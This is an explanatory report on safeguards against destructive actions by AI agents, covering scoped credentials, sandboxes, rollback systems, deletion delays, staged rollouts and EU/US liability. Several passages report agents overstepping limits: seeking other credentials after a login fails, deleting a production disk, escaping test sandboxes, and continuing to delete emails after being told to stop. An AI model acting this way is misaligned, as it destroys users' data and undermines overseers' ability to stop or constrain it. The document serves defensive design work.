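Some protections work even when the agent chooses the wrong action and the user approves it. An agent can't delete a disk if its login doesn't allow it, and a deletion does little harm if the hosting company keeps the disk for two more days. These protections cost money or make the work less convenient, and one carelessly granted login can defeat several at once.

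### Narrow and short-lived credentials

A credential limits the damage only if it allows less than the agent might try to do, and most allow far more. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one analysis in which accounts on several cloud services used 1 per cent of their permissions, and another in which 99.8 per cent of 447,000 automated GitHub jobs had more access than they needed. An agent may use the excess permissions that people mostly leave alone.

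Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, gave 11 models 544 simulated tasks, each with three narrow tools and three powerful ones. Any of these tools could do the job, but the narrow ones returned temporary faults such as connection errors. Six of the models used a powerful tool in more than 30 per cent of tasks while untried narrow ones remained. Better models did so in under 10 per cent, but errors affected them too. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool in 5 tasks before trying any narrow tool, in 13 after trying one, and in 35 after trying two. The PocketOS agent likewise looked for another credential after a login failed.

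An administrator can limit an agent's access by job role, but one role covers many different tasks. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tested a small model that selects from 15 permissions based on the task description before the agent starts. On synthetic office tasks, role limits alone removed 27.9 per cent of the agent's risk-weighted access, and adding the model raised this to 84.4 per cent.

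However, in 21 per cent of cases the model withheld a permission that the task needed. Those tasks would either fail or need the user's approval again, and a user whose agent fails at one task in five may well give it an administrator's login. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) therefore argues that researchers should also measure wrongful refusals, delays and the burden on users, and notes that the field has no agreed way to do so.

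Credentials that expire can also limit the damage. According to Abdelwahab, Railway offers a connection for agents that uses short-lived tokens, stores none on the user's disk, and lets the user choose which projects the agent can reach. The PocketOS deletion would have failed if the token had expired, but expiry doesn't prevent an agent from doing damage while its token is still valid.

### Test systems and sandboxes

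A company can have the agent work on a copy of its system, with separate data and separate logins. If the agent makes a mistake there, the company only has to rebuild the copy. PocketOS had such a copy, but the token worked on the live system too. A full copy costs money, and somebody has to keep it similar to the live system. Microsoft's tests missed the defect behind the November outage because its test machines were too different from the live ones.

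A sandbox separates the agent's commands from the rest of the computer, usually by restricting which files they can reach and often by blocking network access. It can stop an agent that is tidying one project from wiping the user's home folder. Zhong and colleagues examined six popular coding agents. Two used a sandbox by default, three left the choice to the user and one had none. Sandboxes that didn't suit the work contributed to 41 of the 290 reports of damaged or exposed files. Some blocked legitimate tests and builds, and repeated offers to run commands outside the sandbox pushed users to turn it off. Even with the sandbox on, an agent could delete the project it was working on.

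A sandbox may also have a gap that nobody notices until an agent uses it. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) describes several models that escaped test environments, in some cases through an unintended internet connection. Several of these models were doing cybersecurity exercises, which reward finding gaps, so the cases are weak evidence of how often an agent doing office work would leave its sandbox.

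### A file system that can go back

Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS that leaves the original files unchanged until the user commits the agent's edits. It writes each new version to a separate store and records every change in a journal. The agent sees its own edits but can't commit them. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. The agent can then return to any earlier snapshot. Reading a password can't be undone, so YoloFS asks the user before the agent opens a file outside the permitted folders.

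In 11 test tasks, a routine command did hidden damage. One command, for example, was supposed to check code for errors but deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten of the tasks. With YoloFS, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight. It accepted the changes in the other three because they looked like part of the job, but the user could still reject them. On 112 ordinary tasks, users answered 0.4 prompts per task instead of 0.9, and the success rate was about the same. Reading and writing slowed by 2 per cent at most.

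The projects with hidden damage had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so the agent could easily spot a missing file. After a long session on a real project, the user might have to review hundreds of changes, and an inexperienced user could commit a deletion without recognising it. Keeping the old versions for a month after the commit would protect that user too, but would use more disk space. YoloFS also covers only files on the user's computer, so it couldn't have reversed the request that the PocketOS agent sent to Railway.

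### Actions that nobody can fully undo

Some researchers apply the database idea of a transaction to agents, so that an agent's changes either take effect completely or leave no trace. Few systems can do this yet. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works, found that only 27 offered a way to roll back changes, and that even fewer could reverse effects on the outside world.

*CoAgent* (2026) builds each tool in three parts. When an agent deletes a database, for example, the tool saves the contents, deletes the database, and keeps a script that can restore it. The tool has to save the contents first because the deletion destroys the information that the script needs. External emails and payments can't have such a script, so the system marks them as unrecoverable and holds them until the agents ahead in the queue have finished.

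*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also delays outside effects. It makes file changes in a shadow copy, holds messages and network requests in an outbox, and checks the whole task before releasing anything. This can catch a series of steps that each look reasonable alone, such as an agent reading a log that contains a secret key, summarising the log and preparing a message based on the summary. In a test, Cordon stopped all 45 rule-breaking tasks, compared with 14 for adapted versions of existing defences. It wouldn't necessarily stop an action that breaks no rule, such as deleting a database that looks unused but isn't.

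Once a message or payment has left the outbox, the agent can only try to compensate for it. *POLAR* (2026) describes a system called SagaLLM that prepares a compensating action for each step in advance and runs these actions in reverse order if something fails. For a payment, the compensating action might be a refund, but a refund that arrives two weeks later doesn't undo a missed rent payment.

Undoing an action can also cause new damage. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for an exact restoration. Somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full, the person or agent restoring it must not need anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. In their experiments, restoring the saved version of a file also erased edits a second writer had made after the agent's. A program that merged the two versions kept both sets of edits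 when they were in separate paragraphs, but left overlapping edits unresolved. In a database, removing a table the agent had created also removed a row somebody had since added to it. The database then looked as it had before the agent acted, so nobody checking it would have known the row was missing.

### Delayed deletion and separate backups

After the PocketOS accident, Railway added a 48-hour delay to deletions, which also covers a disk's backups. Abdelwahab outlines how the software calculates a deletion time and marks the disk as scheduled. Railway then emails the customer a link for cancelling. Even a customer who didn't understand the original request can cancel the deletion if they notice the loss in time.

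The delay takes up some of Railway's storage and occasionally confuses a customer. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon describes deleting a disk again because it still appeared in the list, although the first deletion had worked.

Delayed deletion also doesn't cover everything an agent can delete. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had lost data through a command inside a database asked for the kind of rescue PocketOS got. A reply explained that the cases were very different because the PocketOS agent had deleted a whole disk through Railway's own interface. A command inside the database never passes through that interface, so the 48-hour delay doesn't apply. Railway did less about token access. Abdelwahab promised to "take another look" at how customers choose a token's access, but didn't announce narrower access by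 default.

Other companies have made similar changes. ScyllaDB, a database company, used to delete a customer's nightly backups along with the database cluster, but now keeps them for one day by default. Customers can set this period anywhere from zero to 60 days, and an agent deleting a cluster could set it to zero itself. Snowflake's *Snowpark Container Services job service* describes a change under which Snowflake takes a snapshot before deleting a certain type of disk.

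A delay before deletion becomes permanent has to last until somebody notices the loss. The PocketOS deletion caused visible trouble by the next morning, but the prescription relay kept working for three days after its database disappeared, so a 48-hour delay would have ended a day too early.

Backups can protect data for longer if the login that deletes the data can't delete the backups. A company can send copies to a separate account through a login that can add files but not change or remove them. Copies out of the customer's reach saved the data at PocketOS and DataTalks.Club. If the same login controls both the data and the backups, an agent may be able to delete the backups just as easily. Railway documents a command that deletes backups, with an option to skip the confirmation prompt. Restoring also needs care, because one of Railway's restore commands overwrites the current data, including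 anything customers have entered since the backup.

### Rate limits and a second person

A rate limit restricts how many actions a login can take in a given time. If Summer Yue's email service had let her agent delete only 50 messages an hour, she could have reached her computer with most of her inbox intact. A rate limit would not have helped PocketOS, where a single request deleted the disk. Rate limits also slow down legitimate bulk work, such as clearing out 5,000 old newsletters.

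Two-person approval still relies on human judgement, but the second person isn't in the middle of the task and may know something the user doesn't. Suppose each person approves 40 per cent of harmful actions. If their mistakes are independent, 16 per cent get past both. If they read the same misleading description, the figure could stay close to 40 per cent. A rule like the one Amazon introduced after the Kiro outage also delays every change it covers, and a florist who works alone has no second person to ask.

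### What staging would have changed at CrowdStrike

In a staged rollout, a company sends a change to a few machines first and continues only if they keep working. The security company CrowdStrike didn't stage an update to its Windows software on 19 July 2024. The faulty update was live for 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports major disruptions at hospitals and airlines, and cites Microsoft's estimate that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 per cent of Windows machines. Withdrawing the update didn't repair machines that had already crashed, and The Pragmatic Engineer's *The biggest-ever global outage* describes the fix as slow and manual.

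CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch that had existed since February. One part of the software expected 21 values, but another supplied only 20. Earlier detection rules accepted anything in the twenty-first position, so the software never had to read it. A rule in the July update checked that position, so the software tried to read a value that didn't exist, and Windows crashed.

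If CrowdStrike had sent the update to 1 per cent of those machines and waited, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The wait could have been short, because each machine crashed soon after loading the file. CrowdStrike now sends such updates to a small test group and then to larger and larger groups, with time to check the results at each stage. Customers can also choose when to receive them. But some computers now wait longer for protection against new attacks.

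Software could make an agent follow the same order. If a user asks the agent to change a setting on 200 servers, the software could let it change two, then block the rest if those two start to fail. Staging mainly catches faults that appear quickly and when only a few machines have been changed. It would probably have missed Microsoft's July defect, which caused no trouble for more than three months.

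### Keeping a failure from spreading

Once a mistake reaches another organisation, that organisation's own protections matter most. A filter like the one Verizon lacked in the 2019 route leak rejects a customer's wrong routes but leaves the customer connected. Filters need regular updates, because a customer that acquires new addresses may be unreachable at those addresses until somebody adds them to the filter. A cap on the number of routes is simpler to maintain, but a router that reaches the cap will typically close the whole connection.

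The kind of spare capacity the N-1 criterion requires limits the damage whether a storm, a technician or an agent caused the first failure. But the owner has to pay for equipment that is partly idle most of the time.

When spare capacity runs out, operators can cut off some users to keep the system working for the rest, which engineers call load shedding. The server that can answer 100 requests a second can be overloaded by 60 new ones a second if programs send each one up to three times. If it refuses half of the new requests and the programs that sent them don't try again, the other 30 produce at most 90 attempts a second. The queue then shrinks, and the server can gradually accept everyone again.

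Power grids can stop a collapse by disconnecting some customers, as they did in Europe in November 2006. But this load shedding couldn't stop the voltage cascade in Spain, and in Texas it also cut power to gas sites that supplied power plants.

Operators can also disconnect the part of a network where the trouble started, as L3Harris did to stabilize the FAA's network. But a disconnected part loses any support it was getting from the rest, as Italy's grid did in 2003.

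### One request through the layers

The office manager's request to remove whatever the relay company isn't using shows how unevenly these protections work. Each row of the table covers the case where the protections in the rows above it are missing or have failed.

| Protection | Effect on the request |
| --- | --- |
| Login that can't delete databases | The deletion fails |
| Sandbox on the manager's computer | None, because the database is in the cloud and the agent needs access to it |
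| Second approver | Stops the deletion if that person knows about the monthly job |
| Rate limit | None, because the agent deletes only one database |
| 48-hour deletion delay | None, because it ends a day before the relay stops |
| Backup under a separate login | Engineers restore the addresses once they find the cause |
| Spare capacity at the rival relay | Clinics switch without overloading it |
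| Load shedding at the rival relay | Some clinics have to wait, but the rival keeps working |

A company with only the sandbox, the rate limit and the delay would still lose its data. The narrow login prevents the accident and takes little effort to set up, but somebody has to do it before the manager makes the request.

### Why the failure rates don't multiply

Suppose a company has a login with limited permissions, a deletion delay and a separate backup, and each safeguard fails one time in ten. If they fail independently, all three fail together one time in 1,000.

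Suppose that, one time in 20, the agent gets hold of an administrator's login that can delete anything, cancel the delay and erase the backup. The rest of the time, the protections fail independently, at a rate of about 5.3 per cent each. Each protection still fails one time in ten when tested separately, but all three now fail together about one time in 20. That is 50 times as often as we would expect from multiplying their separate failure rates. Adding a fourth protection that the same login can switch off would barely change this.

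A shared assumption has the same effect. At CrowdStrike, the program that checked new rules was also built for 21 pieces of information, and the test rules accepted anything in the twenty-first position, so several layers of testing missed the same mismatch. At the relay company, the agent's decision, an impact estimate and a second approver's review could all rest on the assumption that 27 days without activity proves nobody needs the database. An engineer can find such weaknesses by asking, for each powerful login and each assumption, which protections would fail with it.

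### When the protection causes the outage

Safeguards also cause outages. Hochstein (2017), in *A conjecture on why reliable systems fail*, proposes that once a system is reliable enough, most of its major incidents involve either an attempt to fix a smaller problem or unexpected behaviour by something meant to improve reliability. He gives three examples from Amazon's cloud: in 2012 a program that monitored storage servers had a memory leak, in 2015 healthy storage servers took themselves out of service, and in 2017 staff were investigating a slow billing system. E.ON's attempted repair in 2006 also fits this pattern.

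Three chosen examples can't show how common this is. Even if Hochstein is right, the safeguards may still be worth having. Suppose automatic backup systems prevent 18 of the 20 major outages a company would otherwise have each year, but cause three new ones. The company then has five outages instead of 20, even though the backup systems caused three of the five.

Hochstein's *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (August 2026) extends the argument to agents that repair live systems. It responds to *On-Call Is Now Theatre* (2026), in which Tane says he wants agents to investigate alerts, fix what they can and call an engineer only for problems they can't solve. Tane has a commercial interest, since he is building a product for this. Hochstein expects such agents to handle many incidents successfully, but he worries about the rare incident they can't handle, where they keep trying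 repairs and make it worse before anyone steps in. Engineers would then have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents had changed, perhaps while the agents were still changing things. This is a prediction, but companies have begun using agents this way. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes Claude as the company's first responder when automated software builds and releases fail.

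Google engineers Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues argue in *AI in SRE* that no tool available to an agent should be able to take down a live service by itself. To move traffic away from a group of servers, an agent must request approval from a separate control system, which checks that the remaining servers have enough capacity and limits how often anyone can do this. Agents have no standing access, every tool must offer a dry run, and people must be able to interrupt any action.

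The control system is also meant to improve reliability, so Hochstein's conjecture applies to it too. However, engineers can test a fixed capacity check much more thoroughly than everything an agent might try. People also need to be able to interrupt an agent without its cooperation. Summer Yue's agent kept deleting emails after she told it to stop, but cancelling its login would have ended its access to her inbox.

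## Who is responsible for preventing the harm?

No single party can prevent every accident, because each controls a different step. The user makes the request, the developer shapes how the agent carries it out, the service that accepts the command affects how easily data can be lost, and the infrastructure operator influences how far a failure spreads. The law doesn't always hold these parties liable for the steps they control. In both the European Union and the United States, someone who loses only money because of a stranger's agent often has no claim against the stranger or the developer.

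### The case for each party

The user chose to delegate the task, benefits from it and usually supplies the login. Only the user knows what the request was for. If users never had to pay for an agent's mistakes, they would have less reason to limit its access or test their backups. But an inexperienced user can't judge what a command will do. Having to pay for mistakes wouldn't help such users recognise a dangerous command, though it might discourage them from using agents at all.

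Developers can study mistakes across millions of sessions, and one change to an agent can protect all its users. They also sell agents partly on the promise that customers needn't understand the commands the agents run. However, a developer can't know that a particular pharmacy relies on a particular database.

The service that receives the command has information that the user and the agent often lack, such as how many programs are connected to a disk. It can also delay deletions, whether a person or an agent requests them. One argument against holding the service responsible is that the command arrived with a valid login, and most customers who delete something want it gone.

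Infrastructure operators already have to prepare for storms, worn-out equipment and staff mistakes, so they don't need to predict what an agent will do. A filter at Verizon would have stopped the 2019 route leak, whatever its cause. But if operators always paid for the damage, everyone else would have less reason to be careful.

| Party | What it can foresee | A cheap protection | What it stands to lose |
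| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User | The purpose of the task, but rarely what depends on the target | A narrow login and a separate backup | Its own data and business |
| Developer | Which mistakes agents tend to make, but not where the next will happen | Review of destructive commands by default | A subscriber and some reputation |
| Service | That some customers will delete the wrong thing | A deletion delay and narrow tokens by default | A customer and staff time |
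| Operator | That some part will fail, but not what will trigger it | Filters and limits on what it accepts from customers | Revenue, repairs and possibly fines |

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the cost of an accident should generally fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. For a deleted disk, that is probably the hosting company. If a company with 100,000 customers spent $50,000 building a deletion delay, it would pay 50 cents per customer. An hour of training on token permissions for each customer would take 100,000 hours in total, and some customers would still make mistakes.

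Who is responsible for preventing the harm depends on the type of accident. A hosting company can't stop an agent from paying the wrong supplier, but the developer can make the agent check the recipient. In a cascade, usually only the operator can see how close the network is to its limit.

### When other people bear the loss

Suppose the prescription relay company has a one-in-100 chance each year of losing its database to an agent. The company would lose $50,000, while clinics, pharmacies and patients would lose $950,000. A separate backup that prevents the whole loss costs $2,000 a year. On average, it would prevent $10,000 in losses a year, but only $500 of that would be the company's, so the company has no financial reason to buy it.

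The agent's developer and the hosting company have even less at stake, because they might lose only one customer's fees. An operator can also harm outsiders, as Verizon harmed Cloudflare, but its own network and customers usually suffer too, and many operators answer to a regulator.

Bad publicity can partly make up for this. Railway added its deletion delay after millions of people had seen Crane's post. But publicity works only if victims can identify the cause, which a patient at the pharmacy counter probably can't do.

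Making the relay company pay for everyone's losses would give it a reason to buy the backup. But if the company owns only $100,000, it can't pay $950,000, and liability beyond what it owns adds little incentive. An insurer could help by requiring a backup as a condition of cover.

### Product liability in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes a manufacturer pay for damage from a defective product even if the manufacturer wasn't careless. It counts software, including cloud software, as a product and treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity.

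The new rules apply to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, after the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) brought the start date forward by one day. Older products remain under the 1985 rules. Member states must also put the new rules into national law.

A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider its foreseeable use, the foreseeable effects of connected products on it, and the needs of its intended users. A developer that sells an agent to florists could therefore find it hard to argue that a florist should have known what "terraform destroy" does.

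The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but a court can order the developer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may have to show only that a defect or causal link is likely, and the developer can then try to disprove it.

A contract can't remove this liability, and a third party's mistake doesn't reduce it. If a defective agent stopped the relay and a patient went without medicine and became ill, the developer could owe the patient full compensation even though the office manager's request was careless. The patient's own carelessness could reduce the amount.

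However, the directive compensates only natural persons, and only for certain kinds of damage. It doesn't cover pure economic loss, which is financial loss that doesn't result from a covered injury, property damage or data loss. The table shows how these rules would apply to earlier examples if they had happened in the EU and involved a defective agent placed on the market after the new rules began to apply.

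| Loss | Covered? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PocketOS's booking records | No | A company lost data it used for business |
| A driver's extra cost of hiring another car | No | Pure economic loss |
| Coursework at DataTalks.Club | Probably not | Students got it back at no cost to themselves |
| An inbox like Summer Yue's | Only if she didn't use the emails for work | Even partly professional data is excluded |
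| Illness from missing medicine | Yes, if the defect caused it | Personal injury |

The directive therefore offers little to the people in the best-documented accidents. Some could still have a claim under a contract or their country's negligence law, which the directive leaves in place.

### What counts as critical under the AI Act?

The EU's AI Act imposes duties before anyone is harmed, but the main ones apply only to "high-risk" systems. Sharma and Pursiainen explain that in critical infrastructure, these are AI systems used as safety components in running digital infrastructure, road traffic, or supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. The Act requires that people can oversee high-risk systems, but it doesn't ban full automation.

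These duties were due to begin in August 2026. An amendment in force since 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Models of high-risk systems on the market before the relevant date can generally stay on sale without meeting the new duties until their design changes significantly.

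The amendment also narrowed the meaning of "safety component". The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that a system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The amended articles, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exclude systems used solely for convenience or non-safety automation, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

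An office agent at a utility could fall on either side of this line. In the earlier example, an agent removes duplicate customer records and deletes the one that marks a gas compressor station as critical. Tidying records is ordinary automation, but the deletion could contribute to a winter blackout in which people die. A regulator could argue that the exception applies, but the developer would probably reply that it built a general office agent and never intended it for critical infrastructure.

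If the utility itself adapts a general agent for a safety task, it can become the provider and take on the legal duties. The original developer must then help by providing documents and technical access, unless it clearly specified that customers must not turn its agent into a high-risk system. Developers therefore have a reason to include that prohibition in their terms.

Companies that supply AI systems or use them at work, including ordinary agents, must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, taking account of each person's training and experience. Under the amended text, they don't have to guarantee any particular level of understanding, so a short course might satisfy the duty without teaching an office manager what a database deletion can break.

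### Negligence and contracts in the United States

To win a negligence claim in the United States, a person must generally show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and caused their loss. Giving an agent an administrator's login without a backup might well be unreasonable. The duty is often the hardest part to establish when the person suing is a stranger to the defendant and has lost only money.

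In 1997 part of an office tower's wall collapsed in Manhattan, and the city closed the surrounding streets. Nearby shops lost weeks of business, but New York's highest court ruled in 2001 that shops with purely financial losses could not sue the building's owner for negligence. The court feared liability to an unlimited number of people. State laws differ, but the same concern applies to an agent that cuts off a service used by thousands of businesses.

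Even an injured person may have no claim against an infrastructure operator. During New York's 1977 blackout, a tenant fell on the dark stairs of his building. The electricity company had been grossly negligent, but a New York court ruled in 1985 that it owed him no duty because the customer for the stairs' electricity was his landlord, not him.

A software company's contracts with its customers commonly exclude lost profits and cap compensation at about what the customer paid over the past year. A firm that pays $200 a month for an agent might recover $2,400 for an accident that costs it $500,000. The cap doesn't apply to people outside the contract, such as a car rental firm's customers, but they face the limits on negligence claims instead.

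Many states refuse to enforce these liability caps in cases of gross negligence, which is much worse than an ordinary lapse. Delta Air Lines says the CrowdStrike outage of 2024 cost it more than $500 million, while CrowdStrike says their contract limits its liability to less than $10 million. In May 2025 a Georgia judge let Delta pursue a claim of gross negligence, without deciding who was right.

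US courts have not settled who pays when an agent accidentally damages someone else's system. The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its AI comes from a Canadian small-claims tribunal, which in 2024 ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 because its chatbot had misinformed him about discounted fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. But the chatbot only gave information to the airline's own customer, so the ruling is of little help in deciding who is responsible for damage to outsiders.

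### Official advice on control systems

Operational technology is the hardware and software that control physical equipment, such as pumps, valves and circuit breakers. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) with two other US bodies and agencies from six other countries. The document advises operators to limit AI's active control of such equipment unless a person is involved in the decisions. It warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them, and that AI can increase the risk of cascading failure by coupling actions more tightly.

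The advice is stricter for language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". According to the guidance, companies typically use them in business offices, while simpler predictive models are used closer to the machinery. The guidance favors systems that send data out of the control network without giving the AI a permanent way back in. An agent at a water company could still read a copy of the pump records and recommend a repair, but it couldn't switch off the pump.

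CISA also advises operators to test AI away from live equipment, keep a way to return to manual control or ordinary automation, and maintain the skills their staff would need to make that switch. It says they should require suppliers to disclose AI features and let the operator turn them off. The guidance makes people ultimately responsible for physical safety, but it is not legally binding.

A person can't approve every useful action in time. Sharma and Pursiainen accept full automation for balancing a grid's load within milliseconds, if engineers have built in safeguards, but would require human approval for restoring service after a failure. This division seems sensible, since E.ON's staff in 2006 had time to check their plan before connecting the busbars.

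Operators also can't apply advice to tools they don't know about. Thapa and colleagues use the term "shadow AI" for unapproved or undocumented AI in an organisation, such as a public chatbot that an employee uses to find a fault. An employee could bring in an agent the same way. Giving employees logins that can't reach the control system would protect the operator better than a policy they haven't read.

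### Would an investigation reveal the agent?

Public bodies investigate many large infrastructure failures. FERC and NERC examine major US blackouts, grid operators and regulators examine those in Europe, and the Federal Communications Commission investigates US telephone outages. For cloud and software outages, the public usually depends on the company's own account, as with the Microsoft 365 outage of 12 November 2026. The company has little reason to emphasise its AI product's role, and Amazon attributed the Kiro outage to user error.

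The AI Act could bring in outside authorities. The European Commission's *Article 73* requires providers of high-risk AI to report serious incidents to national authorities, generally within 15 days of learning about them, or within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate and tell the authorities before altering the system in ways that could affect later findings about the cause. This requirement could preserve important evidence when an agent's model changes often.

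This duty will produce little information for now. It formally began on 2 August 2026, but the rules that determine which infrastructure systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027. Even then, a blackout that engineers repair within a day may not count as "irreversible".

Many infrastructure incidents would also be reported through other channels. According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, the Commission's draft guidance from September 2025 proposed that sectors with equivalent duties under NIS 2, the EU's cybersecurity law for essential services, report most incidents under those rules instead. A final report under NIS 2 must give the likely root cause, but the law doesn't specifically require it to state whether an AI agent was involved.

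Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* notes that developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. This duty has applied since August 2025 and doesn't depend on the high-risk list. But a developer can't report an outage it doesn't know about, and the customer whose agent caused the outage may never tell the developer.

Investigators also need records that distinguish the agent from its user. Many agents act through a person's login, so the log shows only the person's name. CISA recommends recording the AI under an identity separate from those of people and ordinary machines. Without that, investigators of the winter blackout would see only that the compressor station's record had been deleted months earlier under an office worker's name, and they might never ask whether an agent had done it.
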